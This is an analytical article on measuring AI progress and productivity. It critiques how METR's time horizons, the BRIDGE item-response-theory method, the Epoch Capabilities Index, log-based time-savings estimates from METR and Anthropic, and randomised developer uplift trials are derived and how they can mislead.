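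The guarantee requires the timed tasks to be a random sample of the whole collection. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier results. Other methods have people label more of the items the judge is least certain about. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes how these methods correct for the uneven selection by weighting each labelled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If researchers time one in ten of the difficult tasks and one in 100 of the easy ones, each timed easy task counts ten times as much as each timed difficult one.

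This weighting fails for the tasks that matter most to the current trend. If nobody will pay for month-long baselines, those tasks have no chance of being selected, and no weight can correct for that. Timing even a small random sample of them would let the method work, though with wide uncertainty. Without such a sample, any estimate for month-long tasks depends on assuming that the judge's errors follow the same pattern as on shorter tasks.

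## Inferring task length from which models succeed

A task that only the strongest models complete is probably hard, and hard tasks usually take people longer. Researchers can therefore estimate a task's length from a record of which models completed it, without reading its description or timing anyone. The statistical methods come from educational testing, where examiners have to estimate both the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty from the same answer sheets.

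### Ability and difficulty from one table

Item response theory does this with a formula for the chance that a given model completes a given task. The two-parameter version is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The task's discrimination, a, sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The table gives the chances for three invented models and four invented tasks.

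| Task | Model A (θ = −1) | Model B (θ = 1) | Model C (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo (b = −2, a = 1) | 73% | 95% | 98% |
| Repair a parser (b = 1, a = 1) | 12% | 50% | 73% |
| Break a cipher (b = 1, a = 3) | 0.2% | 50% | 95% |
| Write a compiler (b = 3, a = 1) | 2% | 12% | 27% |

The parser and the cipher are equally difficult, but success on the cipher is much stronger evidence that a model is better than Model B.

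Researchers see only the successes and failures, and search for the values of a, b and θ that best fit them. Not every model has to attempt every task. If only strong models attempted a task, its raw success rate would make it look easier than it is, but the fitted difficulty accounts for those models' ability.

METR's formula has the same shape, but it sets each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time, and fits a slope for each model instead of each task. Item response theory sets no values in advance, so its scale has no units. The predicted chances of success stay the same if you add five to every θ and b, or if you double every θ and b and halve every a. Converting a difficulty of 3 into hours requires some tasks with known human times.

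### BRIDGE

Liu and colleagues make that conversion with BRIDGE. They started with METR's published results on its original 170 tasks and added results from SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, GDPval and MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. They counted a model as successful on a METR task if it completed the task in at least half of its runs. The combined table had results for 51% of model-task pairs.

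After fitting the two-parameter model to the whole table, they fitted a straight line to METR's tasks to predict the logarithm of human time from difficulty. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. If the typo in the invented table takes ten minutes, the parser, which is three units harder, takes 2.26³ or about 11.5 times as long, just under two hours. The compiler, another two units harder, takes almost ten hours. Since Model B has an even chance on tasks with a difficulty of 1, its 50% time horizon is just under two hours.

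The same line gives a length for every untimed task in the table. Liu and colleagues also used it to convert the ability of the most capable model from each two-month period into human time, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months.

The inferred lengths depend on what counts as success. Liu and colleagues treated each of 38 Kaggle contests as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median entry and winning a medal. The inferred lengths ranged from under a minute to several hours for a valid entry, and were mostly between four and 64 hours for a medal. That ordering is sensible. But for GDPval, another model graded the work from 1 to 5 without seeing an expert's version, and a 4, which the grading prompt describes as "close to meeting the requirements", counted as success. The inferred lengths for GDPval cluster around 4–15 minutes, which seems short for tasks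 that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to reflect their real work. A lenient grader would make the inferred lengths too short. Liu and colleagues don't compare them with the times that GDPval's professionals reported.

### How accurate the inferred times are

On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times rose steadily across the annotators' time categories and matched them better than prompted models' estimates did. But the annotators' categories are a doubtful standard, since METR's contractors typically took much longer on the four short issues they tried. BRIDGE's scale comes from METR's human times, so its estimates ought to resemble the contractors' times, yet they too are short, clustering around 4–15 minutes. Four issues are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that these issues are easier for models than METR tasks that take people equally long.

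The Cybench result is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues report that 92.3% of the inferred times were within a factor of two of the first-solve times, but the R² was only 0.45. This could happen if most of the challenges took similar times. Assuming that R² refers to log times and the errors follow a bell curve, guessing the same typical time for every challenge would already put about 80% of the guesses within a factor of two. The low R² could also come from a few estimates that were very far off, since even one or two would matter with only 40 challenges.

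First-solve times are also the wrong times to match, because they come from the fastest team, while BRIDGE's scale is based on the typical times of METR's contractors. Accurate estimates should therefore usually have been longer than the first-solve times. The close agreement between the two suggests that BRIDGE underestimates how long a typical expert would need.

BRIDGE estimates a task's length as the time people take on METR tasks that are equally hard for models. This equals the task's actual length only if models are as good at that kind of work as they are at METR's. Models are far weaker at OSWorld's desktop tasks than at software, so BRIDGE would presumably estimate that the desktop tasks are very long, and the results wouldn't show that models are weak at them. The method therefore can't be used to find out which kinds of work models are unusually good or bad at.

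### Removing results

To test how much the estimates depend on a full table, Liu and colleagues randomly removed between 10% and 70% of the results and refitted the model. With half the results removed, the rank correlation between the new and original difficulties was 0.97. With 70% removed, it was 0.94, and the correlation for the models' abilities was 0.98.

So the fit is stable, and anyone extending it can save money by running each model on a fraction of the tasks. But the comparison is with BRIDGE's own earlier estimates, so the agreement would have been just as close if every inferred time had been wrong by a factor of five. The wide range of task lengths also helps keep the correlation high, as it does in tests of AI judges.

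The real gaps in the table aren't random, either. The newest model with results on METR's tasks is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The table has no METR results for GPT-5 or the Claude 4.5 models, and its version of Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified. A more relevant test would be to hide all the METR results of the strongest models that have them and see whether the other benchmarks give the same ability estimates. Another would be to hide the human times of METR's longest tasks and try to predict them from a line fitted to the shorter ones.

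### Are human times still needed?

BRIDGE removes the need to time people on each new benchmark, but it still depends on the human times in METR's original suite. Any error in those times carries over to every benchmark on the scale, and many of the times for the longest tasks are only estimates. In their plain-language summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Liu and colleagues say that the method uses "a small set of tasks with known human completion times". They are less exact in the paper itself, where they promise forecasts from model results alone in the abstract and conclude that accurate evaluation is possible "without direct human studies".

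The theoretical case for a linear relation between difficulty and log human time also relies on METR. Liu and colleagues assume that capability grows exponentially, so θ, a logarithmic measure of capability, rises linearly over time. METR found that the log of the time horizon also rises linearly over time, so the two must be linearly related. The paper then presents its own exponential trend as independent confirmation of METR's, although that trend was one of the premises.

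This circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because the line relating difficulty to human time fits METR's tasks reasonably well, regardless of the argument for it. The results on other benchmarks also add new evidence. They show the best models' ability rising by about 1.7 units a year, which implies a six-month doubling time if each unit multiplies human time by 2.26. But that multiplier comes only from METR's human times. If each unit multiplied human time by 3 among harder tasks, the same results would imply a doubling time of about four and a half months.

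Tasks that no model has solved are a more serious problem, because any sufficiently high difficulty explains the failures equally well. The fitted value then depends mostly on the assumptions built into the method. The Cybench comparison left out unsolved challenges for this reason, so its accuracy figures cover only tasks that at least one model has solved. BRIDGE can estimate the length of a month-long task only after models have begun to complete it, so it can't provide a scale for the next generation of models in advance.

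### Two hours or five?

BRIDGE estimates that the best models of late 2025 had a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours, with Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first. METR measured Opus 4.5 directly at 4 hours 49 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from the same month, METR reported 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Two hours is therefore believable for that generation as a whole, but it is less than half of METR's figure for Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of six months, that difference equals more than seven months of progress.

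Much of the gap may arise because the two methods average over different things. METR measures how often the model succeeds on tasks that take people the same time. BRIDGE finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, then estimates how long people typically need for tasks that difficult. Because difficulty and human time are imperfectly related, BRIDGE's calculation moves the estimate towards the middle of the range, just as the best guess for the height of a tall man's son is closer to average than the father's height. This adjustment is right for estimating the length of a single task, but it makes a strong model's time horizon too short.

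On a logarithmic scale, the size of the pull is R², which is 0.81 here. If the errors are symmetrical, BRIDGE's time horizon is only 0.81 times as far from the average task length as it would be by METR's method. If the geometric mean of METR's task lengths is five minutes, BRIDGE's two hours would correspond to a little over four hours by METR's method, close to what METR measured. The pull also slows the trend, so correcting for it would shorten a doubling time of six months to about 4.9. The agreement with METR's original seven months would then be partly luck, and BRIDGE's results would fit better with the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR has measured since 2023. This correction assumes that R² is the same throughout the range, which is doubtful because the relation appears much weaker within each part of METR's suite.

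At 80% success the comparison reverses: BRIDGE estimates a time horizon of about 40 minutes for the best models, while METR's first result for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92 on METR's tasks, which means that a model has only a 2% chance of success on a task one unit harder than those it completes 50% of the time. One unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. METR found an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length in its own curves, which would give a model a 33% chance on a task 2.26 times as long as its 50% time horizon. Curves based on human time are flatter because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty for models. Part of the gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons therefore reflects the mix of tasks at each length rather than inconsistent performance on individual tasks. BRIDGE's curves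 are also steeper because it counts several runs as a single success or failure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few benchmarks publish results for individual tasks, but nearly all publish an overall score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat a whole benchmark as if it were one task. A model's predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fixed the otherwise arbitrary scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

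On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. To give such numbers a meaning, Ho and colleagues took METR's time horizons, fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had one, and checked it on the others. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. The paper doesn't attach a unit to the formula, but minutes fit METR's results.

| Model | Capability | Time horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
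|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |

That is good agreement for a method that requires no new experiments, though the line was probably fitted using data from some of these models. The largest error in the table is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis which found that general capability and "Claudiness" explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. Claudiness is a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's models. METR's tasks are mostly software, so an index that also counts vision and mathematics may underestimate such models' time horizons.

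Combining benchmarks clearly improves predictions of time horizons. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its scores predicted worse than assigning every model the average time horizon. This is a reason for caution about BRIDGE's ability estimate for Opus 4.5, which rests on results from that benchmark, although BRIDGE uses results on individual issues rather than the total score.

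The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67), which the formula converts to a doubling time of 4.1 months (3.4 to 5.0), although the main text of the paper gives about five. Small errors matter far more when the formula is extended. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, and an error of 0.1 in that figure would change the time horizon by 45%. A capability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, but the paper gives 17 weeks (2.6 to 30). The two results are close only if a week is counted as 168 hours.

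The index has the same weakness at the top as BRIDGE. New benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate how difficult these benchmarks are. The index also depends on how they group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the models' answers would be the same.

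The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to tie the scale to people's test scores instead of their working time by entering groups of people into the table as if they were models. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the groups came out in a sensible order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and experts in the field at 2.54. When the analysis also included common-sense benchmarks, average people came out above the experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, and the experts had mostly taken hard scientific ones. Each group had only two to four scores, so the exact values mean little, but the reversal shows that difficulty for AI can be used as a proxy for difficulty for people only in fields where the two roughly agree.

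### Two forecasts from February 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at almost the same time in February 2026, and one forecaster tried to predict their time horizons before METR published them. He added four newer benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted a line relating capability to METR's results for eight recent models. The line matched the latest of those results very well, but few scores were available for the new models, mostly from their developers. The two models shared only one benchmark, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

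The calculation nevertheless put Opus far ahead, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The forecaster suspected that both companies had selectively published favorable scores, and guessed that the two models were nearly equal. His followers on social media expected GPT-5.3-Codex to be ahead.

| | Followers' average | Forecaster's guess | METR's first result | METR after its March correction |
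|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | about 14 hours | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | about 6.5 hours | about 5.8 hours |

(Aigazine, a news site, reported the first result for GPT-5.3-Codex.)

Before the forecaster knew METR's results, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores. Including them made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder. Opus 4.6 had stood out on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.3-Codex had a score on SWE-Bench Pro, so the revised calculation put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead, even though neither model had been tested on anything new. When few models have attempted a benchmark, one more set of scores can change the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the ranking of models tested earlier.

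The forecaster's guesses were each off by a factor of about 1.4 from METR's corrected figures, or about two months of progress at the 131-day doubling time. That is useful for a calculation anyone could do within days of a release. The calculation was much less useful for comparing the two models. METR's figure for Opus was twice its figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the revised calculation ranked GPT-5.3-Codex higher. The original calculation ranked them correctly, but it did so because of the score the forecaster trusted least.

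METR's own figures are also an uncertain standard for judging the forecasts. Using only the tasks METR has kept private, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the guess of 8.7 hours slightly too high instead of too low. Leaving out about 15% of the tasks changes the target by a factor of 1.7, which is more than the factor of 1.4 by which the forecast missed, so METR's result can't show how good the forecast was.

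### A scale without a natural unit

The best models improve along a fairly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while time horizons grow exponentially on METR's chart. Both can describe the same progress because the formula that converts index scores to time horizons is exponential. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the index, o1-mini is about halfway between them, at 2.16. The formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 30 minutes for o1-mini and three hours for GPT-5, so the second half of the jump adds almost six times as many minutes as the first.

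Results on benchmarks can't determine which description is right. Let Θ = e^θ and B = e^b, and the two-parameter model becomes

P(success) = Θ^a / (Θ^a + B^a)

This predicts exactly the same chance of success for every model on every task. If θ rises in a straight line, Θ grows exponentially. Researchers use θ because it is convenient, and the equal steps along its scale come from the choice of a logistic curve. Critics conclude that questions such as whether AI capability is growing exponentially have no answer until someone chooses a unit. They point to an odd result of treating the time horizon itself as capability, which is that going from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

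A gradual acceleration can therefore appear or disappear with the choice of scale. A sudden one remains visible if the conversion between scales is smooth, because the conversion stretches steps just before and just after the change equally. This makes the break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024, when capability growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, more interesting than the general shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues had seen a similar change in time horizons. But in simulations without any acceleration, the method still detected a false break 38% of the time on average. One critic also notes that many new reasoning benchmarks arrived in 2024, together with the first models trained to reason at length, and that METR's suite shifts from single steps to longer tasks at a similar level of ability. If the newer tests separate models more sharply in ways that the fitted curves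 don't fully capture, both measures could show the same break because of the tests rather than faster progress.

The best reply to the objection about units is that human time has a meaning outside the statistical model. METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An employer pays twice as much for two hours of work as for one, whatever curve researchers fit to AI models' results. Researchers could also test a claim that task length doubles every six months by timing people, whereas nobody can check independently whether two steps on the index are equal.

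Critics answer that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how human completion times rise with difficulty. The time a person needs seems to rise steeply as a task approaches the limit of their ability, so a model that improves steadily could complete tasks of rapidly increasing length. Task length also depends on who does the task, as METR found with its contractors and maintainers. These are good reasons not to call a doubled time horizon a doubling of intelligence, but the doubling can still describe how much labour a model can replace on tasks like METR's.

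This defence applies to BRIDGE and the converted index only where the line they use to convert results to human time holds. Dozens of timed tasks support that line at one hour. A one-month figure would still be given in human time, but it would come entirely from the models' results and an extension of the line, without anyone having done a month-long task.

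## Estimating time saved from logs of real AI use

Logs of real AI use contain the kind of long, messy tasks that benchmarks leave out, and they are easy to collect because the software already records them. An AI judge estimates how long the logged work would have taken a person without AI, and researchers divide this estimate by the time the person actually spent to get the time savings factor. A factor of 4 means the work would have taken four times as long without AI. Unlike a time horizon, the factor describes a person and a model working together on tasks the person chose, so it is hard to convert into a measure of the model's ability or the person's productivity.

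### Seven people's coding sessions

In February 2026, METR published a prototype of the method. Seven of its technical staff contributed 5,305 transcripts of January 2026 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR calculated a factor for each person on each day.

To estimate time spent working with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was working with several agents. This method can overestimate the time if someone types one line and then stops working, and underestimate it if they type one line and then spend an hour checking the code, since both count as ten minutes.

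Two OpenAI models estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised what the agent had done, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce the parts that succeeded. Its instructions were to assign zero minutes to requests the user rejected or abandoned, and to time spent setting up agents, which nobody would do without AI. It was also instructed to ignore bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed. The person's own time on failed sessions still counts, so failures lower the factor.

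The judge has to infer success from what the user types. If the user moves on to a new topic without complaint, the prompt tells the judge to treat the previous work as successful. METR found that the judge also tends to assume success when a user quits without comment. And because it reads each transcript separately, it misses cases where someone starts a new session to retry a failed task.

METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issues. On a log scale, the judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones, and they were typically within a factor of two to three of them. If the 34 estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.68 to 0.91, but it should be wider because so few people made the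 estimates. That range includes the 0.74 Cognition reported for its judge. METR compares its 0.83 with the 0.67 that developers achieved on Anthropic's tickets, but those developers predicted logged hours before they started, while METR's staff judged finished work.

In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the person's. METR therefore treats the factors as soft upper bounds.

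| Staff member | Active days | Hours a day with Claude Code | Main agents running at once | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 11.3 | 2.32 | 11.6 |
| B | 19 | 4.1 | 1.52 | 6.3 |
| C | 18 | 3.9 | 1.40 | 5.1 |
| D | 11 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3.9 |
| E | 20 | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.3 |
| F | 20 | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| G | 11 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

METR resampled each person's days to allow for chance and gives the range as about 1.5 to 13. The top of that range is hard to believe as a measure of productivity. Taken literally, A's figures mean about 131 hours of engineering per active day, or the output of about 20 full-time engineers over the month. METR doesn't believe people with a factor of 10 create ten times as much value.

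METR also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were below the speedup calculated from their transcripts, and most were below its 90% interval. People's own estimates may also be too high, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

### A hundred thousand conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic applied the same ratio to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%, a factor of 5. METR took the time with AI from timestamps, but Anthropic had Claude estimate the times with and without AI from the transcript.

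Anthropic prompts Claude to allow for time spent reading, thinking and carrying out suggestions outside the chat. But a transcript doesn't show how long the user later spent checking facts, rewriting the text or continuing in another session. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for this work and that the true savings are probably smaller.

Missing even a little of the time a user spends on a task can greatly inflate the estimated saving. A 90-minute task with an 80% saving takes 18 minutes, a speedup factor of 5. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and finishing the work, the total is 38 minutes, which reduces the saving to 58% and the factor to 2.4. The largest speedups are the most sensitive to missing time. Anthropic's example of curriculum development, estimated at 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, has a factor of about 25. An extra hour spent adapting the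 material would bring that below 4.

The estimated saving also varied between tasks, from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. It suggests that the difference may be due to the unrecorded work or to the older models used in those trials.

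### Success by estimated task length

Logs can also be used to estimate something like a time horizon. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million Claude.ai conversations and a million requests sent through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use Claude. All came from one week in November 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded. The researchers averaged the time estimates and success judgements for each type of task in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American jobs, then fitted a line relating success to task length.

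On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those over five hours, but on Claude.ai it fell much more slowly as tasks got longer.

| | METR's time horizon | API requests | Claude.ai conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Customers | Users |
| Source of task length | Timed people or expert estimates | Claude's estimate | Claude's estimate |
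| Who or what judges success | Mostly a scoring program | Claude | Claude |
| Human help along the way | None | None within a request | The user can correct and redirect |
| Task length at 50% success | About 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |

The 19-hour figure is weak evidence of what Claude can do alone, because a user who breaks a large job into steps and corrects each one is doing part of the work. The API figure is closer to METR's, but some of the agreement may be luck, because the success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer. If the decline is linear, it is roughly three percentage points per hour. The crossing would then move to about two hours if Claude's judgments of success were five points too generous, or to about five hours if they were five points too harsh. That range is about as wide as the gap between METR's figures for Sonnet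 4.5 (about two hours) and Opus 4.5 (about five hours).

The result also depends on how the researchers weight the data. The average API request had an estimated length of 1.7 hours, and 49% of requests succeeded. A downward-sloping straight line fitted to individual requests would pass through those averages, so it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. The published line crosses 50% later, probably because it gives each type of job task equal weight, regardless of how many requests involved that task.

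The most important difference, as Appel and colleagues point out, is that METR assigns tasks, whereas users choose their own. As a result, the success rate in logs can fall even when models improve. In an invented example, a model can complete 30 out of 100 ten-hour tasks. Users choose 40 of the 100 to try, including 27 that the model can complete, so the logs show a success rate of 68%, compared with 30% on assigned tasks. If a better model can complete 50 of the tasks, users may become bolder and try 75, of which 48 succeed. The logged success rate then falls to 64%.

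Logs are better evidence of what a model can do at least once. If an agent finishes a week's work from a short instruction, it can do that task, regardless of which other tasks the user chose not to try. METR's note makes this point about impressive one-off results and adds that transcripts can reveal kinds of failure that a tidy benchmark misses.

### The work that people give to AI

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They mostly did high-level design themselves, and made the decisions that required knowledge of the organisation. One engineer said they usually didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. So logs of AI use contain the tasks where people expected to save the most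 time, and leave out much of their other work.

METR's note illustrates the effect of leaving out that time. A researcher codes with AI for four hours at a factor of 4, then spends four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, for a total of 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall factor is 2.5. If the researcher also spends two hours using a chatbot for other work and saves far more time there, the overall factor could exceed the coding factor of 4, but METR thinks this is unlikely for its staff.

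People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind, with examples including dashboards, extra documentation and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. In METR's validation sample, one person judged that 3.5 of eight code changes would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The judge's estimate counts all the hours such work would have taken without AI, although nobody would have spent them.

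The extra work can still be useful. Anthropic's staff mentioned small tools that speed up later tasks, and one researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to a problem at once. But estimates from the logs measure only how long the work would have taken without AI, which may be far more time than it was worth. In METR's most extreme session, with a factor of 196, someone typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes without AI. A person working by hand might have looked at three or four of the tools and picked one.

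Specialisation can also inflate the estimated speedup, because the judge estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, while people mostly do work they are especially good at. If a job would take that engineer eight hours and a specialist four, and the specialist finishes it with AI in one, the estimated speedup is 8 instead of 4. The estimate can also be too low when people work outside their expertise. Anthropic's staff described using Claude for such work, including a backend engineer who built a complex user interface. Without AI, that engineer would probably have needed longer than the generic engineer, or would have left the job to a colleague.

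Running several agents at once makes it harder to count the hours a person worked. Suppose someone supervises three agents for an hour, and each produces what would take a person two hours. METR counts the hour once and gets a time-savings factor of 6. Counting the full hour separately for each agent would give a factor of 2. METR's method is right for measuring how much work the person's hour produced.

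Person A, who had the highest factor, often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours or more. Across the seven people, days with more agents running had higher factors. METR doesn't claim that the extra agents caused this. People may run more agents on days when they have work that suits agents, and the tasks they add to keep the agents busy may matter less.

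### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is how much more a person or organisation achieves with AI than without it. METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure it, which give different results because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster.

- Uplift on old tasks compares how long people's pre-AI mix of tasks takes without AI and with it.
- Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the mix people choose once they have AI.
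- Uplift in value compares how much people achieve in the same time, allowing them to change their mix of tasks.

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each, with or without AI.

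Before AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day. With AI, the same output would take 4.8 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 8 / 4.8 = 1.67, or 67%. The engineer now produces four documents and four pull requests a day. Those would have taken 24 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 24 / 8 = 3, or 200%. The value of a day's work rises from √(4 × 0.8), about 1.79, to √(4 × 4) = 4, an uplift of 124%.

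The same calculation applies to the researcher with four hours of coding and four of meetings, if the value of the day depends on both in the same way. The table also includes an extreme case in which AI makes pull requests 100 times faster.

| Speedup on half the day's work | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 4 times | 60% | 100% | 150% |
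| 5 times | 67% | 124% | 200% |
| 100 times | 98% | 900% | 4,950% |

The factor of 2.5 from METR's note is therefore the uplift on new tasks. In a pre-AI workday of four hours of coding and four of meetings, the same speedup would save only three hours. The gap between the two measures is small when AI saves little time but becomes very large as it saves more, so logs become a worse guide to value as models improve.

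Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the conditions under which uplift in value always lies between the other two measures. People must know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. Doubling every output must also double the total value. Real people may misjudge where AI helps, or spend time on AI now because they expect to benefit later. METR accepts that such behaviour could reverse the order of the measures.

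In the extreme case, people do large amounts of work that they would never have done without AI. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and Cunningham and Whitfill show that the uplift on them can overstate the gain in value by any amount. One of the two began building personal apps only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had made the job faster, but not enough for him to bother. In a made-up example, if an app takes 200 hours by hand, ten with an older tool and two with the new model, the speedup estimated from the log is a factor of 100. But someone who chose not to build the app when it took ten hours probably valued it at less than ten hours of their time, so their gain is less than fivefold.

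METR uses this distinction to criticise Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy. Anthropic applied the time savings from its conversations to the tasks in each job, and concluded that current models could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years. In METR's rough reconstruction of the calculation, 11% of work, weighted by wages, becomes five times faster, for a total gain of about 17%. The list of tasks comes from jobs as they were before AI, so one might expect the estimate to be too low.

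METR thinks it is more likely an overestimate, because the fivefold saving comes from the particular requests people send to Claude. Claude may translate a paragraph five times faster than a person without speeding up all of a translator's work fivefold. If people move towards the requests where Claude helps most, the logs can show a large saving even when the gain in value is very small.

Appel and colleagues later multiplied the time savings by Claude's success rates, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data. The estimate also fell, to between 0.7 and 0.9, when they assumed that slow tasks hold back the rest of a job. They left out types of task with fewer than 200 conversations in their sample of a million, a threshold they chose because it reproduced their earlier result. Including rarer tasks would have raised the estimate to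 about 5 points a year.

Asking people about value avoids some of these problems. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This method relies on people's judgement of their own work, but it doesn't automatically credit them with every hour an unnecessary task would have taken.

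### Why trials no longer settle the question

A randomised trial should show how far off the estimates from logs are. In METR's trials, developers describe tasks they intend to do, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. The two groups of tasks should therefore be equally hard on average, so no judge has to estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%).

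METR (2026) describes a second trial, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories from August 2025. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved.

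Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part in the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of every ten and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if developers hold back all the tasks where AI saves 60%, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

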